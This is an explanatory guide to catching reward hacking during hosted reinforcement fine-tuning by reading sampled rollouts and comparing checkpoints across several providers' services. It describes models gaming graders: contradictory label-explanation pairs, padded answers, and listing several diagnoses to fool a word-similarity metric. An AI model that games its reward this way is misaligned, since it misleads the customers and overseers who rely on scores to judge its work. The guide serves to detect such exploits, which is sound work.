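# Reading sampled outputs and comparing checkpoints during hosted reinforcement fine-tuning

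## Why a rising score has to be checked by reading

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model further on a particular task. The customer supplies questions and a grader, rather than ideal answers for the model to copy. The grader is a program, or a second language model with instructions, that gives each answer a numerical score. The model answers the questions, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In a hosted service, all of this runs on the provider's machines, and the customer sees only part of it.

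The running example below comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a detailed public guide to its hosted service. OpenAI is closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the one model it supports, o4-mini, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Other companies also offer reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a very similar service for o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) announces that Amazon's version also supports models whose weights anyone can download.

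### One training step

OpenAI's example concerns a fictional company, Copernicus, whose clients send it questions about its security. The model has to return two fields, a label for whether the company's written policy covers the question ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. The customer stores a reference label and a reference explanation for every question.

The grader has two parts. One compares the model's label with the reference label and returns 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The other is a language model, GPT-4o, which compares the explanation with the reference explanation and the text of the policy and returns a number from 0 to 1. Each part makes up half of the reward, the score that one output receives:

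reward = 0.5 × label score + 0.5 × explanation score

At the start of each training step, the service has the model attempt every prompt in a batch several times. Each complete attempt, including any tool use, is a rollout. Sampling involves chance, so the rollouts for one prompt differ. For example, one question is "Will data transmitted to/from your services be encrypted in transit?" The Copernicus policy mentions strong encryption for stored data but nothing about data in transit, so the right label is "needs review". The four rollouts below are invented examples of what the model might produce, but their explanation scores follow the worked examples in OpenAI's grading instructions.

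| Label | Explanation | Label score | Explanation score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs review | Stored data is encrypted; encryption in transit needs confirming | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| needs review | Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| yes | Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| yes | All data is protected with encryption | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

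The service then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI's guide describes this only as a "policy-gradient" update, which means a small change that makes high-reward outputs more probable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, compares each rollout's reward with the average for its prompt. The average here is 0.53. The first rollout is reinforced most strongly, as it should be. But the second scores 0.22 above the average, so it becomes more likely too, even though it contradicts itself and promises a client something that isn't in the policy.

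What happens next depends on how often the model finds the first answer. If it finds it often, the average climbs past 0.75 and the second answer starts to lose ground. If it rarely does, the second answer may be the best on offer and training will settle on it. In OpenAI's sample data that is a live possibility, because the prompt holds only the client's question. The policy text sits in the grader's instructions, where the model in training never sees it. Whatever the model learns about the policy, it learns from scores. (If all rollouts for a prompt score the same, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* points out, there is nothing to learn from.)

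The service repeats the step many times with new batches. At intervals it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that step, which the customer can query later.

### Exploits

The second rollout is a small example of an exploit, a pattern of output that earns reward without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is the learning of such a pattern. OpenAI describes this as a shortcut that earns high scores "without real skill". The model does not need to intend this, because the training update is based on the score, and this rollout scored well.

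It was good for two reasons, both visible in the configuration. The part that scores explanations receives neither the question nor the label, so it cannot detect that the two fields disagree. And the reward is a sum, so a correct label makes up for a false explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates this second effect in medical advice, where a grader checks each answer against a long list of criteria and adds up the points. After training, a small open model's score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same language model applied both sets, so a difference between graders cannot explain the gap. When the researchers regrouped the training criteria so that several had to be met together, without rewording them, they recovered about a third of the loss.

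Any grader causes some loss of this kind. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes grading as compression, because a grader turns everything a customer cares about into one number, and very different outputs end up with the same number. A valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. In the questionnaire, an output can earn a reward of 0.5 with a correct label and a wholly false explanation, or with a perfect explanation and the wrong label.

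### Why the average does not settle it

The figure that customers watch is the average reward, and they would like to know whether a rise in it is real. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a model grader's score as the true quality of the output, plus the grader's bias towards things like length or self-praise, plus noise. Averaging over many outputs gets rid of most of the noise. It leaves quality and bias added together, and nobody can recover two unknown numbers from their sum. (These researchers keep the term "reward hacking" for runs where bias grows while quality stalls or falls. The usage here is wider, since a model can improve at a task and learn an exploit in the same run.)

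A grader that only passes or fails answers makes the arithmetic easy to see. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines two error rates for it: the share of wrong answers that it passes, ρ⁺, and the share of right answers that it fails, ρ⁻. If the model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, then

average reward = *p* × (1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − *p*) × ρ⁺

Suppose half the model's answers are correct at the start and the grader grades them all correctly, so the average score is 0.50. If the average later rises to 0.65, the model could now be getting 65% right. It could also still be getting half right, with the grader passing 30% of the wrong answers, or it could have become worse and be getting 40% right, with the grader passing about 42% of the wrong answers.

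A grader's error rate can move like this even if the grader stays the same, because the rate is an average over the wrong answers the model is currently writing, and training changes those answers. Constant leniency does less harm to the comparison. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) observes, a fixed bias shifts a grader's whole curve by a constant, so it cannot by itself produce a rise. The more harmful bias is the kind the model learns to exploit more heavily as training proceeds. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls with an unchanging grader. They also show that what can be observed during such training is, in general, not enough to detect the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

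### Why a validation set does not settle it either

The usual protection against a misleading training score is a validation set, a group of prompts kept out of training on which the service scores the model at intervals. This guards against memorised answers but not against flaws in the grader, because these services use the same grader for both sets, and the model can exploit a flaw just as easily on a new prompt as on an old one.

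A model can earn points on OpenAI's sample data without learning anything about the company. The training and test sets have three questions each, and in both sets the correct label is "yes" for two of the three. A model that answers "yes" to everything therefore gets two thirds of the label points on both, worth 0.33 on average. OpenAI offers these six lines only as an illustration, and elsewhere warns customers against lopsided labels, but a larger data set with the same skew would allow the same result.

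The best evidence comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the grader. Every 25 training steps, the training grader and a panel of three much stronger models both scored the model's answers to 300 unseen prompts per subject. The training grader's average score rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Of the points the model had newly won from the training grader since the previous check, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in the medical run and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

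In every run, the training grader's average on those unseen prompts peaked at or very near the last checkpoint, so anyone watching only that average would have had no reason to stop. With a stronger grader, the two scores stayed close, though the panel still rejected between 15% and 28% of newly gained points. The panel consists of models and can be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement with a better grader and only approximate the error rate.

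Microsoft advises customers that a large gap between training and validation reward may indicate reward hacking. This check can catch a shortcut that works only on the training prompts, but a shortcut that works everywhere raises both rewards together, so the run looks healthy. For example, in Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a grader marked a model correct on 31.3% of held-out questions, though only 6.7% of the model's answers contained the right one. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a hosted run in which padded answers raised scores by as much as 20 to 30 points.

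OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward, so an exploit that inflates that reward makes the checkpoints that contain it more likely to be kept.

### Exploit, faulty grader or overfitting

Odd outputs may come from overfitting rather than an exploit, meaning that the model has learned the training prompts and not the task. For example, it gives a perfect answer to "Do you have a dedicated security team?" and a poor one when a client asks who handles incidents. The grader scores both answers accurately. Training reward keeps climbing while validation reward stalls, so the customer can use the scores to spot this problem, although OpenAI cautions that training averages fluctuate because each step uses different prompts. The obvious fix to try is more varied training questions.

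A faulty or overly harsh grader can also take reward away from good outputs. For example, the questionnaire's output format accepts any text as a label, but the check on the label is case-sensitive, so a model that writes "Needs review" with a capital N scores zero for a correct judgement. OpenAI's *Graders* gives a similar case, in which a check on tool use fails the model for submitting 1 where the reference has 1.0. Code graders can also crash, and the service then records a grade of 0. A low score from such a grader is weak evidence about the model, and a later rise may be too, if the model has only learned the expected spelling.

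When a model exploits the grader, bad outputs get rewarded on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The grader then needs to be stricter, whereas a harsh grader needs to be loosened. A customer who mistakes an exploit for harshness and loosens the grader will increase the reward for the exploit.

### What a reader adds

OpenAI tells customers to inspect the model's behaviour on a representative set of prompts before deploying it, even if the reward looks good. It considers a grader hacked when the model gets high scores from the grader but low scores from human experts. Experts help because they can judge the output against everything the customer wanted, including what the customer failed to write into the grader.

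Reading helps partly because someone who sees the question, the label, the explanation and the policy side by side will notice within seconds that "needs review" does not go with "Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit". A customer could fix that by passing more fields to the grader. Standards that nobody thought to list are harder to deal with. In a medical run with their stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from before and after training. The panel chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the list of criteria, but chose the *untrained* model's on 78.4% when it was not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and very little to what it should avoid. A more careful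 grader would not have helped much, because the list was incomplete.

The panel was standing in for a human reader there, and human readers can also be wrong. But a reader can at least judge whether Copernicus would want to send this answer to a client, which no part of the grader checks. Such judgements can also improve the training. Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that uses audits, which are outside verdicts on whether outputs are correct. In their experiments, auditing only some of the outputs was enough to reduce the accepted errors and raise the share of correct answers. Their method changes the training update, which a hosted customer generally cannot do, but the customer can rewrite the grader and run the job again.

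## What hosted services let a customer read

A hosted service may show the customer only a small part of what the model writes. OpenAI publishes a sample log from a real job. In one training step, the grader scored about 500 attempts at training prompts and 20 at validation prompts. The customer could read the validation attempts but got only averages for the training attempts.

How much a customer can read depends largely on who runs which part of the training loop. OpenAI and Microsoft usually run all of it and store the validation outputs for the customer to read. Amazon runs most of it but can call the customer's own grader, which lets the customer keep copies of the outputs. Fireworks AI, which trains and serves models on its own machines, shows individual rollouts on a dashboard. With Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service, the customer's own program runs the loop and receives everything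 the model writes.

### OpenAI's evaluation runs

When a customer starts a job, OpenAI automatically creates an evaluation and links it to the job. Each time the service scores the model on the validation set, it stores an evaluation run, which holds the prompts, the model's answers, the graders' output and metadata. The Copernicus customer can open the run from step 5, find the question about encryption in transit, and see the label, the explanation and the score. The run from step 20 has the model's later answer to the same question.

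OpenAI advises customers to look closely at the run from the final step and compare it with earlier runs to see how the behaviour has changed. It also suggests using the runs to find where the grader is too lenient or too harsh, which means reading each answer alongside its score.

If the grader has several parts, OpenAI reports an average for each. On the Copernicus job, the customer gets one curve for labels and another for explanations. If the explanation curve climbs while the label curve stays flat, the model may be explaining itself better, or it may have found something that GPT-4o overrates. The customer then knows to read the explanations first.

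A grader that is a language model can also explain its scores. In the sample log, GPT-4o wrote about 140 tokens (word fragments) for each answer it graded, far more than a score alone needs. Microsoft, whose service has the same type of grader, notes that customers can prompt it for explanations. This is worth doing, because a score of 0.5 for "Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest" is puzzling until the grader adds that the answer assumes something the policy doesn't mention.

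The biggest gap in what customers can read is the model's reasoning. o4-mini works through a problem in writing before it answers, and OpenAI does not show customers this text, though its API can return a summary of it. In the sample log, a training rollout averaged 3,376 tokens, about 3,330 of which were reasoning, so someone who read every answer in full would still have seen only one or two per cent of what the model wrote.

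The hidden reasoning matters because training acts on it. OpenAI describes the method as reinforcing the model's "chain-of-thought", another name for this reasoning, when a response scores well. Customers do get the average number of reasoning tokens at each step. OpenAI says this number often changes drastically during training, and treats such a change as a sign that the model is responding to the reward. The model may have learned to reach the same reward with less reasoning, or a higher reward with more. Customers can't tell from the number whether the extra reasoning went into the security policy or into guessing what the grader rewards, which makes some exploits harder to catch.

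### The three checkpoints that survive

OpenAI saves a checkpoint at each validation step but keeps only the three with the highest validation reward. This is a sensible protection against overfitting because it keeps checkpoints from before the validation reward started to fall.

If a model learns to exploit its grader, the same rule can delete the last checkpoints unaffected by the exploit. OpenAI does not discuss this case, but it follows from how the rule works. In the hypothetical run below, the Copernicus model starts writing long explanations full of made-up detail at around step 20, and GPT-4o scores them too highly.

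| Training step | Validation reward | Answers fit to send to a client | Copy kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 45% | no |
| 10 | 0.59 | 53% | no |
| 15 | 0.66 | 60% | no |
| 20 | 0.70 | 50% | yes |
| 25 | 0.74 | 42% | yes |
| 30 | 0.77 | 35% | yes |

All three surviving copies use the exploit. The service deleted the best model, from step 15. Its evaluation run remains, so the customer can still read its answers to the validation questions, but nobody can test it on new ones. The customer sees only the first two columns and the last, which give no indication that the service deleted the wrong copies.

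How often this happens depends on when the exploit appears and how much reward it earns. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, such a rule would have favoured late copies, but these were not clearly worse than earlier ones. The loss is greater when quality falls, as in the table.

Customers can get around the rule by pausing a job, which makes OpenAI stop training and save the current model. After a safety screening, they can use the saved copy like any other fine-tuned model, for example by testing it on prompts not used in the job. If the results look good, they can resume training from the same point. A Copernicus customer who paused at step 15 would have had a usable copy of the best model, but would have needed to read the runs as they arrived, because by step 30 it would have been too late. OpenAI doesn't state whether copies made by pausing are exempt from the three-copy rule, so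 it is safer to test them straight away.

OpenAI also blocks deployment of a fine-tuned copy if too many of its outputs fail safety screening in any of 13 categories of harmful content, such as harassment and advice on committing crimes. The screening doesn't test whether the model answers security questionnaires honestly, so passing it is no evidence against an exploit.

### OpenAI's service in December 2026

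Little of this is still in operation. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can formally create jobs until 6 January 2027, but reinforcement fine-tuning probably ended on 23 October 2026, when OpenAI was due to shut down o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. By 18 November it had removed o4-mini from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule.

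Customers were due to lose access to the stored outputs next. Evaluation runs belong to a separate product called Evals, which OpenAI had made read-only by mid-November and scheduled to close on 30 November. If it closed on schedule, customers now have only what they exported. OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, a tool for testing prompts and models.

A customer who did export the outputs may want to grade them again, for example to see whether a revised grader would have caught the exploit. A fair comparison also requires the old grader, but the version of GPT-4o that grades the Copernicus explanations is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, so the original scores are worth saving along with the text.

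### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft's service on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, still uses this design. At first customers had to wait until a run ended before they could evaluate it. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (GinaLee, 2025) explains that, because of this delay, a badly chosen grader or a case of reward hacking could waste a lot of time and money before anyone noticed. In August 2025 Microsoft introduced linked evaluations to fix this. The service now creates an evaluation when the job starts, and customers can see the prompts, responses and grades at each checkpoint step while training continues.

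Customers can partly control how much output there is to read. One setting fixes how many training steps pass between evaluation runs, and another fixes how many samples each run uses. By default the service sets both. More frequent runs make customers more likely to see an exploit soon after it appears.

Foundry also pauses a job automatically when the combined cost of training and grading reaches $5,000. The customer can then deploy the most recent checkpoint or resume training. This pause is a good time to read sampled outputs, and possibly the last convenient one, because Microsoft applies no further cost limit after the job resumes. Customers can also pause earlier. Microsoft's July 2025 guidance describes pausing a job to inspect its checkpoints and continuing only if more training is needed.

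Of these providers, Microsoft (2026) most directly tells customers to read outputs. In April it told them to inspect outputs and evaluation metrics throughout training rather than wait for final scores. It lists two signs of reward hacking. Evaluation scores may improve while the visible quality of the outputs gets worse, or responses may satisfy the grader without doing what the customer wanted, as when a tool call passes a pattern check but makes no sense.

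Neither sign is visible in a chart of rewards. Microsoft's guidance describes a model that decides when to escalate a problem, and recommends giving it a tool to check first whether the recipient is available. If the grader checks only that the model called the escalation tool, a model that escalates everything to someone on holiday gets full reward. A reader who opens a few responses will see that it never checked who was available.

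Customers who read the grades next to the answers can also catch simple setup mistakes. Microsoft warns that if a grader refers to a data field by the wrong name, the job may fail silently or score incorrectly. Someone who sees the correct answer "Paris" with a score of zero will quickly suspect the grader.

Foundry limits what customers can read in much the same way as OpenAI's service. For training prompts, Microsoft describes average rewards and average numbers of reasoning tokens, but no other information about the reasoning. An endpoint grader, which Microsoft has offered in a private preview, could fill part of this gap. It sends each response to a remote address for scoring, and a customer who runs the program at that address could save every response it receives. The ordinary code grader can't do this, because Microsoft runs it without network access.

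Microsoft is also narrowing access. Its retirement schedule, as of June 2026, had the base o4-mini model retiring on 16 October 2026. New customers lost the option to train o4-mini when the base model retired, but existing customers can continue training it until at least 16 April 2027 and use their fine-tuned versions until 16 October 2027. Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, the invitation-only alternative, out of preview in May 2026, but the schedule has that base model retiring on 6 February 2027.

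Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announces a separate service that applies reinforcement learning to a company's own data and processes, inside the company's compliance boundary. The service began as a private preview that Microsoft's engineers set up with the customer, so what those customers can read may depend on the arrangement.

### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon has two services, and Bedrock is the more automated one. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists three models that customers could train as of April 2026: Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

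During training, the customer mainly watches graphs. AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026) describes a live dashboard of rewards, accuracy and loss (a measure of how well the model fits its training data). According to AWS's *Evaluate your RFT model*, a customer who supplies a validation set gets two more graphs. AWS still provides less than Microsoft, because a graph of validation rewards doesn't show the answers that earned them.

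AWS's monitoring advice is also about the curves. It tells customers to watch for average rewards that level off below 0.15, rewards that become more variable, and validation performance that declines while training rewards rise. These are signs that a model isn't learning or is overfitting, but an exploit that works on both training and validation prompts may produce none of them.

Customers read the model's outputs after the job ends. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning* shows how a customer deploys the finished model, enters sample prompts in a test page called the playground, and compares the answers with the base model's. The Copernicus customer could ask both models whether the company encrypts data in transit. This comparison shows how far the finished model has moved from the original, but not when it changed. The answers are also new samples, not the outputs the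 grader scored.

Bedrock, however, lets customers collect much more, because they can write the grader as code that runs on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand. According to HKU SPACE's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, a repost of an AWS walkthrough, Bedrock generates responses, sends them to the customer's Lambda function, gets scores back and updates the model. The function therefore receives the text of every response it grades. A customer who adds a line that saves each response with its score and the time will have a record of the training rollouts, which OpenAI's evaluation runs leave out.

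AWS does not present this as a monitoring feature. The customer has to add the line before training begins, because they can't recover responses that the function has already discarded. The function can save only what Bedrock sends it, which may not include the reasoning. Customers who use Bedrock's other option, where a language model grades the answers according to written instructions, have no function of their own to add the line to.

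### Nova on SageMaker

Amazon's other service, SageMaker, can also train the Nova models. It gives customers more control over training but requires more work from them. As of December 2025, AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* listed validation sets as "not supported during training" and told customers to run separate evaluation jobs instead.

The same guidance tells customers to compare training and validation rewards, and to stop when validation performance gets worse. To do both, a customer would need an earlier checkpoint to evaluate, but the guidance only explains how to find one after training has finished. By then the customer can't stop early, but can train again for fewer steps.

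During the run, the customer watches reward metrics in MLflow, a tool for tracking training jobs. One metric gives the percentages of responses with high, medium and low rewards. This is more informative than an average, because an average of 0.6 could mean that nearly all responses are mediocre, or that most are perfect and the rest worthless. But a response that earned a high reward by exploiting the scoring still counts as high.

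AWS tells customers to run the trained model and the base model on the same test set after training, and to "manually inspect sample outputs for quality". By then, the customer has already paid for the run. As on Bedrock, the grader is a Lambda function, so the customer could save responses as they come in.

Some of this has probably changed, because AWS wrote that guidance when parts of the service were in beta and announced then that it would remove several restrictions. By August 2026, AWS's *Training job submission* described a newer set-up in which each Nova job has one store for the finished model and another for intermediate checkpoints. This could let customers compare stages of training. Customers still have no direct access to the weights of Nova models, so they can query a checkpoint only through Amazon. AWS may also have lifted the restriction on validation sets, which is worth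 checking before planning a run around it.

### Services that show or return every rollout

Fireworks AI lets customers read training rollouts without writing extra code. Its *Monitor Training* describes a dashboard where they can inspect individual rollouts and investigate problems as they come up. The company instructs customers to monitor both the metrics and the quality of the rollouts while a job is running. A customer can therefore read the answers that are shaping the model, including any that show an exploit that has appeared on training prompts but not yet on the validation set. Fireworks AI also offers a lower-level training interface, and its *RFT parameters reference* covers how to save checkpoints and resume from them there.

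Tinker gives the customer more access. When Thinking Machines Lab launched it in October 2025, it offered a few basic operations instead of a complete training job. The customer writes an ordinary program that requests answers from the model, grades them, and sends back the data for the next update, while the lab's machines do the heavy computation. Every rollout passes through this program before it can affect the model, so the customer can save them all, along with their scores and step numbers. The customer also controls when the program saves checkpoints, and doesn't have to use reward to choose which ones to keep.

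Tinker trains open-weight models, which also makes the reasoning easier to access. Models such as Qwen3 write their reasoning as ordinary text before the answer, so the customer's program receives both. The two open-weight models on Bedrock do the same, but the customer sees only what Amazon passes on.

To get complete access, the customer has to write the training loop, fix it when it breaks and store its output. At the rate in OpenAI's sample log, a step produces about 1.7 million tokens, so a 20-step job produces about 34 million, more than anyone will read. But with a full record, a customer who finds a strange phrase in one answer can search for it in all the others and see at which step it first appeared.

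The table lists what each service makes available. The entries for saving responses through the customer's own grader are inferences from how Amazon's services work.

| Service | Text to read during training | Text to read afterwards | Checkpoints to query |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closing) | Validation answers and grades | The same, until Evals closes | Three with the highest validation reward, and copies made by pausing |
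| Microsoft Foundry | Validation answers and grades | The same | Most recent copy after a pause, and the finished model |
| Amazon Bedrock | Training answers, if the customer's grader saves them | New answers from the trained and base models | Finished model |
| Nova on SageMaker | Training answers, if the customer's grader saves them | Answers from separate evaluation jobs | Finished model; intermediate copies in the newer set-up |
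| Fireworks AI | Individual training rollouts | New answers from the trained model | Finished model, and copies saved through the lower-level interface |
| Tinker | Every rollout, with reasoning | Whatever the customer's program saved | Any that the customer's program saved |

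## How to read a rollout

A reader who opens an evaluation run usually finds the prompt, the answer and the score together, and the score is the quickest to take in. It is better to look at it last. One simple way is to copy the outputs into a spreadsheet and hide the columns with the score and the grader's comments. For each output, the reader then:

1. reads the prompt and every instruction the model received, and writes a line on what a good answer would contain;
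2. reads the whole output;
3. checks it against the reference answer and any document the task depends on;
4. records a verdict (good, bad or unsure) and a sentence or two on the reasons;
5. reveals the score and the grader's explanation;
6. notes any disagreement, and which part of the output seems to have won or lost the points.

For the Copernicus question about encryption in transit, the reader first writes "needs review, policy only covers stored data" with the policy open. If the model gave the self-contradictory answer from earlier, with the label "needs review" and an explanation that starts with "Yes", the reader marks it as bad and notes the contradiction. The reader then sees that the score is 0.75, with half marks for the explanation, and can write down where the grader was too generous.

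Writing down the expected answer before reading the output helps because a confidently worded output can change a reader's idea of what the question required. It also exposes bad prompts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. If the reader can't work out what a good answer would be, the problem may be the prompt rather than the model.

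The reader also needs to know what the grader was given. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing the grader's input, instructions and decision with each output. On the Copernicus job, the stored input would show why GPT-4o missed the contradiction.

If the service provides the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, the reader can look at it after judging the answer. The client will never see the reasoning, so it shouldn't make the reader judge a bad answer less harshly, but it may show how the model came to write one.

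### Why the score comes last

A reader's verdict can check the grader only if the reader reaches it before seeing the grader's score or explanation. Someone who sees a score of 0.75 first will probably look for a small flaw that explains the lost 0.25, find one, and stop looking. The explanation can do more harm than the score because it gives the reader an argument for that score. Either way, the reader agrees with the grader more often than they otherwise would, and loses the disagreements that would have revealed an exploit.

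*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that human raters checking an automated tool work without seeing its output or knowing what result the researcher expects. Researchers who check their own tool should also shuffle the samples, since the order can affect ratings. Kirgis and colleagues applied the same principle when they used language models as readers. They gave the models the prompt, the full record of the attempt and the correct answer, but not the result, and asked whether the attempt should have passed.

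Neither group measured how much a visible score influences a reader, so the size of the benefit from hiding scores is unknown. But hiding two columns takes almost no effort. A colleague or a short script can still use the scores to choose which outputs to read, as long as the reader doesn't see the scores.

### A worked example

OpenAI's guide to model graders contains an earlier, simpler grader that anyone can check by hand. The model reads a description of a patient and has to name the most likely outcome or phenomenon in "exactly one phrase", without commentary. The grader is a short program:

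score = 0.85 × word similarity + 0.15 × exact match

Exact match is 1 if the answer and the reference are identical and 0 otherwise. Word similarity is the token_set_ratio score from RapidFuzz, a library for comparing text, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

OpenAI ran o4-mini on 100 cases before fine-tuning it, and 84 answers got less than full marks. The answer "enveloped double stranded linear dna virus" scored 0.85 against the reference "double-stranded, enveloped dna virus". Another answer, "acute rheumatic fever", scored 0.22 against the reference "postinfectious glomerulonephritis", a kidney disease.

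The RapidFuzz documentation explains both numbers. The function returns its maximum value whenever one text contains every word of the other, no matter how much else the longer text contains. In the documentation's example, "fuzzy was a bear but not a dog" is a perfect match for "fuzzy was a bear". The virus answer contains every word of its reference, in a different order and with "linear" added, so it gets the full 0.85 for similarity and nothing for exact match. Replacing "linear" with "circular" would not change the score, even though at most one of them can be right.

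The names of the kidney disease and the rheumatic fever have no words in common, so the function compares their characters. The 0.22 comes from a few characters that happen to appear in the same order in both, not from any medical similarity. "Amygdala" scored 0.18 against "hippocampus" for the same reason.

So when the diagnosis is uncertain, a model could list several. Here is a made-up answer to the kidney question: "acute rheumatic fever, postinfectious glomerulonephritis, iga nephropathy, lupus nephritis". It contains both words of the reference, so its similarity is perfect and it scores 0.85.

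The table shows what a reader might write about these three answers. The notes are invented too.

| Answer | Note before seeing the score | Score | Note afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| enveloped double stranded linear dna virus | Good. Adds "linear"; check that this is true of the virus | 0.85 | Fair score, but a false extra word would have cost nothing |
| acute rheumatic fever | Bad. Wrong disease | 0.22 | Low score is right |
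| acute rheumatic fever, postinfectious glomerulonephritis, iga nephropathy, lupus nephritis (constructed) | Bad. Gives four diagnoses and doesn't choose. Instructions ask for one phrase | 0.85 | Disagree. Same score as the virus answer. The right words anywhere in the list seem to be enough |

The customer can test the last note by adding more diseases to the list and running the grader again; the score will stay at 0.85. They will also get 0.85 if they submit "not postinfectious glomerulonephritis", which rules out the right answer.

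A reader who starts from the scores could easily miss this. OpenAI sorts the imperfect answers into three groups by score and describes those at 0.8 or above as small differences and formatting issues. That fits the answers it prints, such as "gallstone ileus", which lost points only because the reference spells it "gall stone ileus". But the four-disease list would fall in the same group, with a slightly higher score than "gallstone ileus", and a reader looking for serious errors would have no reason to open it. OpenAI's script also prints each answer with its reference and score but not the description of the patient, which a reader would need to add before starting.

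The untrained model averaged between 0.57 and 0.59 on these cases, so always including the right phrase in a list would have raised the reward a lot. That doesn't seem to have happened, since OpenAI reports that the reward stayed flat when it trained with this grader. OpenAI then switched to a language model as grader, and the padded answers described earlier came from that later run.

### From notes to failure types

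To make notes on a few dozen outputs useful, the reader has to turn them into a short list of failure types that can be counted. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes this process in two stages, with names borrowed from qualitative social research. In open coding, the reader writes free-form notes. In axial coding, the reader groups the notes into types.

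*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes writing a list of criteria before looking at any data as a common mistake. A Copernicus customer who starts with the categories "wrong label", "wrong explanation" and "bad formatting" will file the contradictory answer under "wrong explanation" and may never notice that the explanation and the label disagree.

A good note describes what the model wrote and leaves the cause for later, as *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025) recommends. For example, another reader can confirm the note "lists four diagnoses", but "gaming the similarity function" is a guess about the cause, and the model may have listed four diagnoses because the prompt was vague. Dubois and colleagues suggest recording surprising behaviour as well as failures, and where each pattern occurred. This is especially useful during training, because an odd but harmless phrase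 at step 5 may be the start of an exploit.

For long outputs, practitioners often label only the first failure, because later ones tend to follow from it. Bakshi (2025), in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, reports this advice from a course by Husain and Shankar. It works well for debugging an application but can hide an exploit. Suppose the model misreads the patient's symptoms, settles on the wrong disease and then adds three more as a hedge. The first failure is the misreading, but listing four diseases earned the reward. A reader looking for exploits should record both.

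Grouping the notes usually means splitting a vague idea into more precise ones. For example, Dubois and colleagues looked into a cybersecurity test on which a model did unexpectedly badly. They read some of the low-scoring attempts and found that the model sometimes declined key steps as too dangerous or gave up halfway. They found a few more cases by searching for words like "sorry", but this missed refusals that were phrased differently. They then defined four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoiding the task without openly refusing, and refusing throughout.

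Each type needs a definition clear enough for a second reader to apply. An example that almost fits the definition helps more than another typical case. For the clinical task, the reader might define "lists alternatives" as naming two or more different diagnoses without choosing between them. The four-disease list fits, but "gout (gouty arthritis)" doesn't, because it names one disease twice. It also helps to keep an "other" category for outputs that don't fit any type.

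A language model can suggest categories for the notes, but the reader should still sort the notes by hand to find any that don't fit. In the lesson Bakshi describes, the categories ChatGPT suggested left out "did not invoke tool", though the notes contained examples of it.

The guides differ on how many people should do this. Husain and Shankar prefer one person with the final say, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". Dubois and colleagues want several raters for anything subjective, because people disagree. A team can combine the two approaches by having one person write the list, which keeps it consistent, and having others apply it to a sample to test whether the definitions work for them too.

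After defining the failure types, the reader counts how often each one occurs among high-scoring and low-scoring outputs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend this as the first calculation, and point out that cheating that occurs almost only in failed attempts does little to inflate a score. In training, a failure type found mainly among low scores is probably an ordinary mistake, which the reward already discourages. The customer should look first at types found mainly among high scores, because they may be exploits.

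The reader can stop adding types when new outputs no longer produce any. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) suggests starting with 100 varied outputs and personally annotating at least the first 30. After that, a common rule of thumb is to stop once about 20 outputs in a row have added no new types. This finds the common types but may miss rare ones. A failure that occurs in 5% of outputs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 random outputs.

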